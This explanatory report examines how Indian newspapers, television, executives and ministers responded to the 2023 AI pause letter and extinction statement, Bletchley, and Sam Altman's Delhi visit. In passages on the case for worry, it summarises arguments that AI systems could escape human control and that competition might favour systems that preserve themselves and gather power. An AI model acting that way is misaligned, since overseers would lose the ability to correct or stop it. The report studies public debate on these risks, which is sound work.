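# How Indian media and business leaders have received Western warnings of extinction from AI

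## What did the extinction warnings say, and who in India was responding?

Since 2023 the heads of the leading Western AI companies, along with many researchers, have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Indian newspapers, television channels and technology leaders have been responding ever since, first to two short texts from the spring of 2023 and later face to face, when the company heads came to Delhi. Most of the responses are sceptical. Some Indian commentators see extinction as a concern for rich countries, some suspect the companies of using fear against their competitors, and some think such AI is technically implausible. A minority believe the danger is real.

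A frontier laboratory is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. A person can fear such a catastrophe without expecting extinction.

### The two texts

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In this "pause letter", the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories were to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that independent experts would audit.

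The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to halt AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. No Indian company was then training anything on the scale of GPT-4, so a pause would not have stopped any work in India.

The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The institute raised its fears as questions about whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate all the jobs, build minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation, so someone worried only about employment could sign it in good conscience.

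When the press picked up the letter a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stability AI head Emad Mostaque, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems. The institute's counter eventually reached 31,810. Shaastra, the science magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote in 2026 that over 30,000 AI researchers had signed. That overstates the number of researchers, because anyone could add a name, some early names were fake, and the genuine signatories include a schoolteacher and a bookshop co-owner. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

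The second text, the "extinction statement" of 30 May 2023, is a single sentence whose signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did sign this one, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not. The center, a non-profit in San Francisco, confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which makes its list much more trustworthy than the pause letter's. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on the first day.

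The single sentence of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* deliberately contains no date, probability, mechanism or demand. In a short preface, the organisers explained that experts found it hard to voice these worries, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many people shared them. In other words, each worried scientist should know that others were worried, and know that those others knew it too. Because the statement is so brief, a signature reveals very little about what the signatory expects to happen. The brevity also left critics, in India as elsewhere, with no argument to refute, and many turned to the signatories' motives instead.

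The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that in October 2025 more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities, from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) until it is reliably safe and has public support. In September 2026 heads of AI laboratories themselves called for slower development.

### The case for worry

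For the argument behind the extinction statement one has to go to the newsletter that the Center for AI Safety sent out the week after. It starts from capability. Hinton had long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off or more, and no longer did. OpenAI had called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains. The newsletter also offers a rough calculation. Suppose the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is roughly a billion (10^9) seconds, so a person of thirty has used about

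$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}$$

operations, and Google had spent about the same number on training PaLM, its largest language model at the time. This is weak evidence by itself, and the newsletter concedes that crossing such a threshold guarantees no new ability. It does suggest that raw computing power was no longer an obvious obstacle. A further consideration is that AI had begun to help programmers write code, including the code for better AI, and the philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a human-level system able to build a more capable one could improve itself well past human ability.

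A capable AI system becomes dangerous if people lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it when it acts against their wishes. Engineers train a modern AI system on enormous amounts of data and then test what it does, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. This is why the pause letter's signatories complained of "digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off.

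Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, adds an argument from evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin proposed that natural selection operates wherever a population varies, passes on its traits, and contains some variants that spread faster than others. AI products meet these conditions because companies try many versions, copy what succeeds and drop the rest. The newsletter's example is the social media feed, which grew more addictive because addictive versions held users' attention. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to favour systems that replace human workers and, eventually, systems that preserve themselves and gather power. I think the last step is the weakest, since companies and their customers do the selecting and may well prefer obedient systems.

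AI could also lead to disaster through misuse, even if it does exactly what its user wants. Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks's list of dangers included people using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

The last part of the case explains why companies that see the danger might carry on regardless. The newsletter compares AI to overfishing, where each boat gains by taking more and all of them lose when the fish run out. It also describes an analogy from the researcher Katja Grace, who imagines a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. A runner who breaks the ice drowns with everybody else, so even a selfish person should walk. If AI is like overfishing, only an enforceable agreement will slow companies down. If it is like thin ice, convincing them of the danger might be enough. Either way,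 the argument for extinction by loss of control requires that machines become that capable, that control fails, and that competition stops people from acting in time. A critic has to refute only one of these claims, though doing so wouldn't weaken the argument from misuse.

### Indian names on the lists

According to the center's newsletter, citizens of more than two dozen countries, including India, signed the extinction statement. Only three signatories list an Indian institution or company: Hema A. Murthy, a retired professor at IIT Madras; Shrisha Rao, a professor at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore; and Alakh Pandey, founder and chief executive of the online tutoring company Physics Wallah. A fourth, Sanjiv Rai, is listed as founder of Genic AI, with no country given. The signatories include journalists from Bloomberg, Rolling Stone and Deutsche Welle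 and a former prime minister of Nepal, but no Indian journalist, head of an Indian IT services firm or Indian venture investor.

The pause letter's signatories are harder to check. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a personal blog's copy of an early version, includes at least six people with a clear Indian affiliation among its first 833 entries. Hema Murthy appears again, along with M. V. N. Murthy, formerly of the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, Piyush Rai of IIT Kanpur, and Amit Singh Bhatti, a data scientist at the telecoms company Reliance Jio. Umanar D. Bose gives his job as vice president for business development at Kolkata Finance. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, is the only one of the six who started a business. The six are only a sample, since tens of thousands of people signed later, and nobody had thoroughly vetted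 the early names.

At least six people at Chinese universities, institutes and companies signed the extinction statement, among them a dean at Tsinghua University, so distance from California does not fully explain the small number of Indian signatories. Signatures spread through personal networks, and people whose names are missing may have disagreed, not heard of the text in time, or never been asked. The lists show that India's business and media leaders took almost no part in issuing the warnings, but they are poor evidence of what those leaders thought.

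*India and AI* is an undated petition by Rajiv Kumar, Sridhar Vembu and Sharad Sharma, written soon after the pause letter. Kumar chairs the Pahle India Foundation, a think tank; Vembu was then chief executive of the software company Zoho; Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry. They accepted that powerful AI could have "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity, and they cited nuclear non-proliferation and the limits on cloning as proof that countries can agree to limit a technology. They also saw AI as both a chance for a young, developing country to skip stages of growth and a threat to millions of its jobs. They took no clear side on the pause, but proposed that India use the six months to draw up its own blueprint for AI. The petition gathered 749 supporters.

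### Whose replies count

In this report, the Indian media and business elite means two groups. The first is the English-language national and business newspapers and news sites, along with television news in Hindi and English. The second is the people who lead start-ups, venture funds and IT services firms such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, which build and run software for clients, many of them abroad. Pandey, Chopra and Vembu belong to the second group. The professors on the two lists belong to neither, but their views matter because newspapers and television channels often invite such people to explain AI.

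Executives of Indian origin who work abroad count here as part of the Indian response only when they speak to Indian audiences, for example at a summit in Delhi or in an interview with an Indian channel. An executive who has spent a career in California and talks to American reporters about American rules is part of the American debate. Indian outlets still tend to claim such people. When ThePrint, a Delhi news site, covered a statement on AI and the economy organised by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, it singled out the "Indian-origin" investor Vinod Khosla among the signatories.

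### What survives of the coverage

Most articles from English newspapers and news sites are still online and dated, while a Hindi television debate from 2023 survives at best as a video clip, usually without a searchable transcript. Far more Indians follow the news in Hindi than in English, so the record is most complete for a small, well-educated part of the audience. Claims about what "India" thought of the warnings therefore often mainly describe what appeared in English print.

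Much of that print coverage came from news agencies. On 29 March 2023 the Indian agency IANS sent out a summary of the pause letter, and the same sentences appeared in The Morung Express' *Elon Musk, top researchers call for immediate pause*, in the north-eastern state of Nagaland, and in the Lokmat Times on the other side of the country. ThePrint drew on Reuters for its report of the letter. For the extinction statement, it ran a version of a CNN story supplied by another Indian agency, ANI, followed by a note that the text was auto-generated and that the site took no responsibility for its content. Such copy is good evidence that a warning reached Indian readers, but very weak evidence that an Indian editor believed it or had even thought much about it. Ten papers with the same agency text amount to one report and ten decisions to print it. Editorials, signed columns, interviews and studio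 debates by Indians are fewer, but they are much better evidence of what Indians thought.

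## How did Indian newspapers and television report the 2023 warnings?

Indian newsrooms could have sought local comment on the warnings twice in 2023, after the pause letter in late March and after the extinction statement on 30 May. The Wire, DailyO and Entrepreneur India all reported the extinction statement without quoting an Indian. Indian opinions appeared instead on the editorial and comment pages, and they varied much more than the news reports did.

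### The news reports

The Wire, a news site in Delhi, mostly repeated what the organisers had written. *Tech Experts and Insiders Call For Pause on Development of AI Tools* named a few famous signatories of the pause letter, quoted some passages and printed the full text underneath. *Unchecked AI Use Could Pose Extinction Risk* (2023) quoted the one-sentence extinction statement, the organisers' preface and a tweet by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The rest of that article came from NDTV, which reported more than 350 signatories, and CNN, which gave some background on how chatbots might spread misinformation and displace jobs. It reported that hundreds of experts feared extinction, but most of the reasons it gave for concern fell far short of that. It did not explain how AI could kill everybody, quote anyone who disagreed, or mention the Indians who signed.

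The most useful line in the coverage is a tweet by Hendrycks, who wrote that extinction was only one of many urgent risks from AI and that people should also address bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation. He was answering a complaint, already common among critics in many countries, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

DailyO, an opinion site that belongs to the India Today group, published that complaint the same morning. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of 'risk of extinction from AI'*, Amrutha Pagad (2023) asked whether the warning was hype to boost business. She pointed out that the chipmaker Nvidia had become a trillion-dollar company on the day of the statement, and that Elon Musk had announced a rival to ChatGPT less than a month after signing the pause letter. She also noted that people had expected self-driving cars by now. The critics she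 cited were all foreign. Yann LeCun of Meta had not signed the statement, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, had. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College in California, and Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant, had argued in February that ChatGPT strings likely words together without understanding them, which would make such a system unlikely to take over the world.

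Some of these points are stronger than others. Musk's new venture is a fair reason to doubt him, but not the academics who signed. Demand for chips drove Nvidia's rise, as Pagad herself noted. Smith and Funk described the chatbots of early 2023, while the signatories were mainly worried about later systems.

Pagad did present some of the other side's case. She listed four dangers from the center's website (weaponised AI, misinformation, power concentrated in a few hands, and human dependence on machines) and reported that Hendrycks had compared the signatories to atomic scientists who warned about their own work. She ended by wondering whether people were ignoring insiders as they had before the Covid-19 pandemic. She left out the main argument for extinction risk, which is that people could lose control of a capable system.

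That argument had already appeared on her own site two months earlier, in a DailyO article on the pause letter. The article said AI might end humanity by becoming so powerful that it wanted to take over, or by pursuing the same goals as people but with different values. The writer thought that an AI catastrophe no longer seemed "too impossible" and might come sooner rather than later, and compared AI researchers to Marie Curie, who died from years of exposure to the radiation she studied. DailyO therefore published both the most frightened and the most sceptical of these articles. The site evidently had no settled position, and its tone varied by writer.

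Entrepreneur India, the local edition of an American business magazine, published Teena Jose's *AI Poses Threat To Human Existence, Experts In New Warning Letter*. The article quoted only Hendrycks, who explained that the organisers had kept the text to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely risks and the best remedies could all sign. Unlike The Wire and DailyO, Jose noticed that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the six-month pause in the spring, and that senior people from the same companies had now signed the extinction statement. She did not ask why they rejected one and signed the other. A likely reason is that a pause would have required a sacrifice from them, whereas the statement proposed no remedy.

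Jose's readers were Indian founders and investors, who would have been particularly interested in one signatory, Alakh Pandey of Physics Wallah, one of India's best-known start-up founders. He may have signed after the first day, in which case Jose could not have known. Even so, no Indian founder, investor or computer scientist appears in her article to agree with the warning or dismiss it.

Indian readers could find opposite accounts of what Sam Altman thought of the pause letter. *The Curious Case of AI Development*, in Mumbai's Free Press Journal, reported that Altman agreed with the letter's demand but thought it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Jose's account, in which OpenAI's leaders rejected the pause, fits the facts better, since Altman never signed. In June he came to Delhi, where Indian journalists could question him directly.

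### Editorials and columns on the two texts

Three days before the extinction statement, The Telegraph, an English daily in Kolkata, published the editorial *Rising rogue* (2023), which cited the pause letter and Altman's testimony to the US Congress. The Indian government had told Parliament in April that it planned no restrictions on AI and saw it as an engine of growth, a position the editorial board called complacent. The board feared that AI, "either by design or because it goes out of control", could cause an economic crisis, riots or political fraud in India, a country with deep polarisation and a press that seldom holds the powerful to account.

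The board accepted that an AI system might escape its makers' control, and it asked what would happen to a strained democracy if one did. People can find this worrying without believing in superintelligence, and most of the examples depend on people misusing AI. The board's evidence of misuse was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which had spread across the internet the same week.

The Hindu, a national daily from Chennai, published its editorial on the extinction statement on 3 June, and CrackIAS (2023), a coaching site for civil service candidates, reposted it. The editors called the statement alarmist and "too simple to admit the complexity of human society". They attributed the alarm mainly to AI's ability to falsify text and images, and replied that dishonest people armed with AI are one threat among many. This is a poor summary of what the signatories feared, because the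 Center for AI Safety's published case went far beyond fakery and the editors did not discuss the rest of it. The statement itself gave no reasons, however, so the editors were free to supply their own.

The editors were much more sympathetic to concerns raised in other appeals, such as the use of copyrighted data, threats to privacy and dignity, and the difficulty of seeing how AI models work inside. They added that there is "no way to understand the risks" the models pose. This is hard to reconcile with calling the warning alarmist, since someone who cannot assess a risk cannot rule out the worst outcome. The same uncertainty is also a reason to hesitate before ranking that outcome with nuclear war, which may be what the editors meant.

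The editors' proposals were more cautious than their tone. They wanted policies that would keep democratic institutions able to stop dangerous projects, even once AI models can run on consumer devices. They also asked the government to keep a public register of AI risks, test risky models in closed environments and define in advance when it would step in. These measures would have left India better prepared for a loss of control, whatever the government thought about extinction. The editors' last worry, however, was that India would miss the benefits of AI if it did nothing.

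Two weeks later The Hindu ran an opinion article on AI "as friend or foe". According to a summary in Insights on India's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence, as friend or foe* (2023), the article mentions cautionary messages from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Insights on India, another coaching site, tagged the summary with the exam papers in which the subject might come up. Through such sites the warnings reached people hoping to become senior civil servants, but as exam material.

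Several columnists thought a pause was impossible, whatever its merits. Vikram Mehta (2023) wrote in The Indian Express that he was struggling to choose between the arguments, although the headline, *Why we can't 'pause' AI*, ruled a pause out. In The Statesman's *Untamed AI~II*, the writer doubted that governments would act quickly, because most politicians understand very little about AI, or that companies would agree to stop, because they put profit above ethics. The same writer described the pause letter as a warning of an "existential" threat, which made it sound closer to the extinction statement than it was. The letter's own phrase was "profound risks to society and humanity".

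A signatory of the pause letter later defended it on different grounds in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, conceding that a six-month halt had been unrealistic and saying the aim was to start a discussion. If so, the columnists who called a pause unworkable were right, and by arguing about it they contributed to the discussion the letter's backers wanted.

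In May an internet entrepreneur with a column in Business Standard, a financial daily, blamed the panic on the term "artificial intelligence", which he argued makes people imagine a machine with moral judgement. He suggested that Parliament ban the term and require people to say "machine learning". He may be right about the public, but the signatories included many of the people who built these systems, and the name is unlikely to have caused their fears. In July Avinash Malladhi (2023), in *The genie in the machine*, reassured readers of the Hyderabad daily Telangana Today that systems like ChatGPT have no goals of their own and depend entirely on human prompts.

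The weekly magazine Open published both suspicion of AI companies and fear of AI. In *How to Preempt Responsibility*, the writer remarked on the companies' "curious desire" for regulation in the week that Altman asked Congress for it. An Open columnist quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, as predicting that under present conditions a too-powerful AI would kill every human being and all other life on Earth. The columnist agreed that AI did not yet have general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across many fields, but asked how long that would last. This was a better question than most opinion pages asked that year, because anyone who offers reassurance based on current chatbots needs to answer it.

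In December, The India Forum's *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence-III* repeated the complaint about distraction, quoting a warning from the scientific journal Nature that fear of extinction seemed to be driving regulation while more immediate threats grew. Its examples of real harm, neither from India, were a chatbot's false claim that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery and invented court rulings in an American legal brief. The editorials in The Telegraph and The Hindu are limited evidence against the complaint, since they started from the pause letter or the extinction statement but spent most of their space on deepfakes, privacy, jobs and political fraud.

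Mint, a business daily, was more willing to take the long-term worry as a starting point. Its *Policy need not wait for consensus on AGI* (2023) opens by reporting that Musk, Hinton, Bengio and the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son expect machines to think and act like humans soon, and that they worry because researchers cannot fully understand how the systems perform their tasks. In August the paper had also printed *Artificial vs human intelligence* (Nageswaran and Tripathi, 2023), an essay on the "existential race" co-written by Nageswaran when he was the government's chief economic adviser.

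Searches found no editorials on the warnings in The Times of India, Hindustan Times or The Economic Times. These papers may well have published some, so the lack of results does not show that they were indifferent.

### The Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. India, the United States, China and others endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and later acknowledges substantial risks from deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. India thus endorsed a version of the concern about loss of control a few months after The Hindu called the extinction statement alarmist. Before the summit, a writer in The Wire had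 noted that India was among many countries reluctant to rush into regulating AI.

Newspaper editors approved of the declaration, with reservations. Telangana Today's *Global pact on AI* (2023) welcomed it as a milestone and repeated its language about control. The editorial also raised privacy breaches and job losses, and ended by saying that companies would want to prevent regulation so heavy that it killed innovation. Business Standard's editors saw a first big step in three results: an agreement by companies to work with governments on testing advanced models, the declaration itself, and the United Nations' support for an expert panel like the one on climate change. They added that much would depend on what came next.

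The Telegraph's editorial board was the most willing to accept restraint. *Be prepared* (2023) argued that erring on the side of caution is better than letting a new technology run amok. It pointed out that people were still living with damage from social media that nobody had prevented in time, and said AI would probably disrupt far more. The board had called the Indian government complacent in May, but now thought India had "sensed the drift", because Prime Minister Narendra Modi had asked for a wider global framework on ethical AI. It also wrote that business and government seemed to agree, since technology leaders had called for a six-month freeze. This was wrong about the companies that mattered most, whose heads had not signed the letter calling for the pause and whose laboratories had carried on.

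The sharpest Indian criticism of Bletchley came from people who took the dangers of AI more seriously than the editors did. In *Navigating AI's dystopian realities*, a column for Business Standard, Devangshu Datta (2023) called the declaration "diplomatic fiction" because nobody could enforce it and every government that signed it was promoting AI research as fast as it could. AI start-ups had raised more than $50 billion worldwide between January and September 2023, and Nasscom, India's software industry association, expected AI to add $450–500 billion to the country's economy within two or three years. Datta argued that no company or country would give up such sums, so the dangers would be ignored.

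The Center for AI Safety had made a similar argument about competition, but Datta applied it to his own country, describing India as a participant in the race. India at least had the ambition to compete. He mentioned the government's plans to increase its computing capacity fifteenfold and Nvidia's partnerships with Reliance Jio and the Tata Group. He also thought that India, like China, was betting on AI surveillance of its citizens.

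Unlike the news reports, Datta described a specific way AI could cause extinction. He wrote that it could wipe out humanity if governments let it control nuclear missiles, which he expected they would do or had already done. This danger does not require superintelligence or a machine with its own plans. An ordinary error in a system with too much authority would be enough to start a nuclear war, though such a war might not kill everyone. The column's weakest point is that Datta did not explain how he knew governments would hand over the missiles.

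Sanjeev Ahluwalia found the Bletchley declaration bland in *Why the whole world needs to keep the AI genie bottled*, published in the Hyderabad daily Deccan Chronicle. He compared it to climate agreements, in which governments promise to share a goal and then each do as they like. His practical objection was that it covered too much, since a longer list of unfunded concerns makes a workable agreement harder to reach. The Hindu had criticized the extinction statement for saying too little.

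Ahluwalia also cited a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI experts' median estimate for AI that can act without human management was 2045. He compared this with 2100, his date for a climate catastrophe, and concluded that the world needed to act early and together. Yet he ended by calling fears of killer robots a myth, on the ground that robots do only what people program them to do. This is hard to reconcile with his call for early action, because 2045 would be nothing to worry about if machines could only follow instructions. His reassurance also did not apply to the systems that had prompted the summit, which engineers do not program rule by rule.

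### Television

Newspapers contain very little evidence of what Indians saw on television. The Wire repeated a count of signatories from NDTV, a major broadcaster, which shows that NDTV's newsroom was following the extinction statement by 31 May. The count does not show whether NDTV's anchors discussed the statement on air, or in what tone. DailyO's parent company also runs the channels India Today and Aaj Tak, but a DailyO writer's doubts are not evidence of how those channels debated the warnings. It is also unclear how WION, Firstpost, Republic and the Hindi channels presented the warnings in 2023.

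### Agreement and disagreement

By December attention had moved to Delhi, where India hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum of 28 countries and the European Union. Modi spoke there about AI's benefits and its potentially massive harms. *Express View on AI summit in Delhi* (2023), an editorial in The Indian Express, mostly discussed India's lack of computing power, engineers, basic science, and officials willing to release government data, and did not mention extinction. At the end of the month Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of Modi's party, wrote in the same paper that the prime minister had raised concerns as well as opportunities (*Press Pause and Process*, 2023).

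Nearly all the editorial writers wanted both a more active Indian state and the benefits of AI, but they disagreed about which was more urgent. The Telegraph put guardrails first because it doubted that Indian democracy could absorb a shock. The Hindu wanted brakes on AI but also feared being left behind. Telangana Today was wary of too many rules, and The Indian Express saw weak capacity as the main problem. These disagreements are about the pace and strength of regulation, and someone could hold any of the four views whether they thought extinction impossible or quite likely.

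The news reporters and editorial writers also treated the dispute over extinction as one between foreigners. The experts on both sides in Pagad's article worked abroad, as did the authorities that Ahluwalia and The India Forum's writer relied on. The Indian Express came closest to giving India a part in the dispute when its editors complained that the country's reluctance to sign several recent declarations on responsible civilian and military use of AI showed that Delhi had not decided how to approach the global rules. India had signed the Bletchley declaration only six weeks before.

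## What did India hear when Sam Altman visited in 2023 and 2025?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was in Delhi on 7 and 8 June 2023, just over a week after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which he had signed. He repeated the warning to Indian journalists, officials and investors, who could question him in person. By the weekend, though, people were mostly arguing about another of his remarks, on whether a small Indian team could hope to compete with OpenAI.

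### The warning in Delhi

According to Entrepreneur India's *AI Posterboy In Town* (2023), Altman first met Amitabh Kant, India's chief negotiator for the G20, which India chaired that year. They discussed how generative AI could improve life in emerging economies. Later that day Satyan Gajwani, vice chairman of Times Internet, interviewed Altman at an event held by the business daily The Economic Times. On Thursday Altman met Prime Minister Narendra Modi and took questions from students at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi).

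Altman gave the warning at the Economic Times event. The start-up news site Inc42 published the plainest account of it the same day, *AI An Existential Risk, Need Global Laws To Regulate The Space*. "This is an existential risk," Altman said, urging the world to agree on rules. If governments did not "get their act together", OpenAI would try to persuade companies to cooperate, although he admitted that it could not persuade all of them. BOOM's *'Some Jobs Are Going To Go'* adds that he was answering a question about ethical guidelines. He does not explain in either report how AI might destroy humanity or how likely he thinks that is, and the extinction statement gave no argument either.

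Altman came closer to an argument when he described what kept him awake, the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had already "done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". *India could lead global conversations around AI regulation*, by Sanyal and Lele in Business Standard, quoted the rest of his worry, that the system might contain something hard and complicated that his company did not understand and had already set in motion. The fear of losing control of AI begins with the same concern. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says he worries making ChatGPT was 'something really bad'* was unusual in connecting his remark with the extinction statement.

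Altman wanted governments to license the developers of powerful systems, audit them and require safety tests before release. For superintelligence he favoured an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi* quotes his blog post proposing that such a body oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. He told the Delhi audience that India could use its G20 presidency to start the conversation. MLex's *India should take lead on global AI regulations, OpenAI's Altman says* (2023) also quotes him speaking of "a moral duty" in a world where governments had not yet regulated AI.

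Altman also said much that day to reassure his audience. Sanyal and Lele reported him saying that OpenAI was building a tool, not a creature. He expected society to cope with faked videos through watermark detectors and cryptographic signatures, though he worried about systems that could persuade people one to one. Prakash (2023), in *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too crazy*, quoted him calling AI "wildly overhyped in the short term". He meant that people paid too much attention to novelties and underestimated what AI would eventually do, which he expected to make the world much richer. Someone who heard all of this could reasonably have been unsure how frightened he was.

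Reports of the student event at IIIT Delhi were also unclear. Deccan Herald, a Bengaluru daily, began its article with Altman telling the gathering that AI is not dangerous, then reported him saying that nobody can overlook its dangers. The first statement is the reporter's paraphrase, and Altman may well have said something more qualified.

Altman told the students that he and Modi had discussed opportunities for India and "the need to think about global regulation" to prevent some of the downsides. Modi's public reply, in narendramodi.in's *CEO of OpenAI, Sam Altman calls on PM* (2023), thanked him for an insightful conversation, praised AI's potential for India's young people and welcomed collaboration. Modi did not mention risk, and neither did Altman in his own tweet about the meeting, which was about India's technology industry and how the country could benefit. Tweets between a prime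 minister and a visiting executive are courtesies, so these two are weak evidence of what either man believed, but they do show which part of the conversation both chose to publicise. The Tribune's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman meets Modi, discusses global regulation for AI* reported the meeting together with the extinction statement. It placed Altman's "existential risk" remark in Dubai, an earlier stop on his tour, so its readers would not have known that he had just repeated it in New Delhi.

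### "Totally hopeless"

At the Economic Times event, Rajan Anandan, a venture investor who had previously run Google's business in India, asked Altman whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies train at great expense and then adapt to many uses. Business Today's *Anand Mahindra defends OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's statement on India* (2023) has the fullest account of the exchange. Anandan asked whether a team of three very good engineers with $10 million each, rather than $100 million, could build something substantial.

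Altman replied that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that newcomers shouldn't try, but that it was their job to try anyway. He said he believed both things, and added that he did think it was "pretty hopeless".

Altman's answer was defensible as a judgement about money. The Hindu carried a Reuters story on the event, which reported that OpenAI had raised $10 billion from Microsoft, a thousand times the sum Anandan named. Anandan took the answer well. He thanked Altman on Twitter for being clear, quoted the part about trying anyway, and added that 5,000 years of Indian entrepreneurship had taught people not to underestimate the Indian entrepreneur.

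C. P. Gurnani, chief executive of the IT services company Tech Mahindra, shared the clip and wrote that Altman had called it pretty hopeless for Indian companies to compete with OpenAI. "From one CEO to another.. CHALLENGE ACCEPTED," he added. He left out the $10 million and Altman's encouragement to try. DailyAI, a small news site, reported that four million people viewed the tweet, and that many commentators thought Altman arrogant or tactless while others thought he had correctly answered a very narrow question.

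Dixit (2023), in *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*, asked Gurnani what his company had done in AI. Gurnani named a content-writing platform begun around 2015, a chatbot, and a set of AI services for corporate clients. These are business products, and he did not claim that Tech Mahindra had trained anything comparable to OpenAI's models. The same Saturday, Altman protested that people had taken him out of context, because he had been asked about competing on $10 million. He wrote that a better question was what a start-up could do that nobody had done before, and that he had no doubt Indian start-ups would manage that. Dixit (2023) reported in *'Taken out of context'* that Gurnani replied, "Thank you for clarifying. Point taken." The Free Press Journal wrote that Gurnani had "jumped the gun".

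The two executives had settled the matter within a day, but other people kept discussing it. On 25 June Business Today reported that Anand Mahindra, whose group includes Tech Mahindra, had met Altman at the White House and found him "far from sceptical about Indian abilities". A week earlier the novelist Chetan Bhagat had mostly sided with Altman in *Sam Altman isn't totally wrong* (Bhagat, 2023), telling offended chief executives to fix their companies instead of nursing their pride. He argued that Indian firms sell and execute well but cannot innovate, because juniors do not question bosses, society reveres the old, people learn science mainly to get stable jobs, investors prefer copies of Western start-ups, and the country is less open to unwelcome opinions than it thinks.

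Bhagat paraphrased Altman's advice to try anyway, but he also agreed with a criticism of Indian culture that Altman had not made. Altman's doubt was about three engineers with too little money, and it would have applied equally to three engineers in the United States. Gurnani had similarly taken it as an insult to Indian companies. Bhagat's column doesn't mention the danger of AI.

### The minister's answers

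Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, replied to Altman on both subjects. On competition, he told the news site Moneycontrol that Altman was a respected figure but "does not hold the final say on India's AI ambitions", according to Benzinga's summary of the interview. He said India had to build its own capabilities in some areas, including AI, perhaps in partnership with people like Altman.

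The minister had already commented on global regulation in May, before Altman's visit. *Sam Altman meets PM Modi*, a Firstpost article (Das, 2023), reports that he called Altman "a smart man" but said India had smart brains too, with their own views on guardrails. If a "United Nations of AI" ever came about, "more power to it", but India would keep protecting its citizens in the meantime. The Quint printed the same remarks as a counterpoint to Altman's nuclear-agency plan.

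At a press conference on 9 June, the day after Altman met Modi, Chandrasekhar said that India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm", as it had regulated the internet since 2014. This makes sense for a government dealing with fraud and forgery. Scroll.in's *India will regulate AI from perspective of harm* mentioned a doctored photograph, circulated the month before, that showed detained women wrestlers smiling in a police vehicle as if their protest were a sham. But the principle is poorly suited to the danger Altman warned about. If people lost control of a very capable system, it could hurt millions who had never used it, and the failure might happen in a laboratory before any product was released, so Altman emphasised licences and tests before deployment. The laboratories were abroad, so an Indian rule could not have replaced the international inspectors he wanted. Chandrasekhar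 did not reject the idea of inspectors, but he left it to others to pursue.

The minister also said that current AI was "very task-oriented" and could not reason, so it would not threaten jobs for the next few years, though it might after five to seven. He was talking about jobs, not extinction, but this was the nearest he came to judging how capable AI might become. Two days earlier, Altman had said that none of the current systems mattered because progress was exponential. On the minister's timetable, machines might be doing work that requires reasoning by about 2030. He apparently expected the progress that worried Altman, but saw it as a problem for the labour market.

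### Did the row displace the warning?

The dates suggest that the row over Altman's exchange with Anandan did not distract India from his warning in the first few days. Inc42 put the existential risk in a headline on 7 June. Sanyal and Lele's report that evening covered licensing, audits and Altman's sleepless nights but left out the exchange, as did The Quint's summary of the visit. Gurnani's tweet became news around 10 June, after these articles had been published and Altman had left for Seoul.

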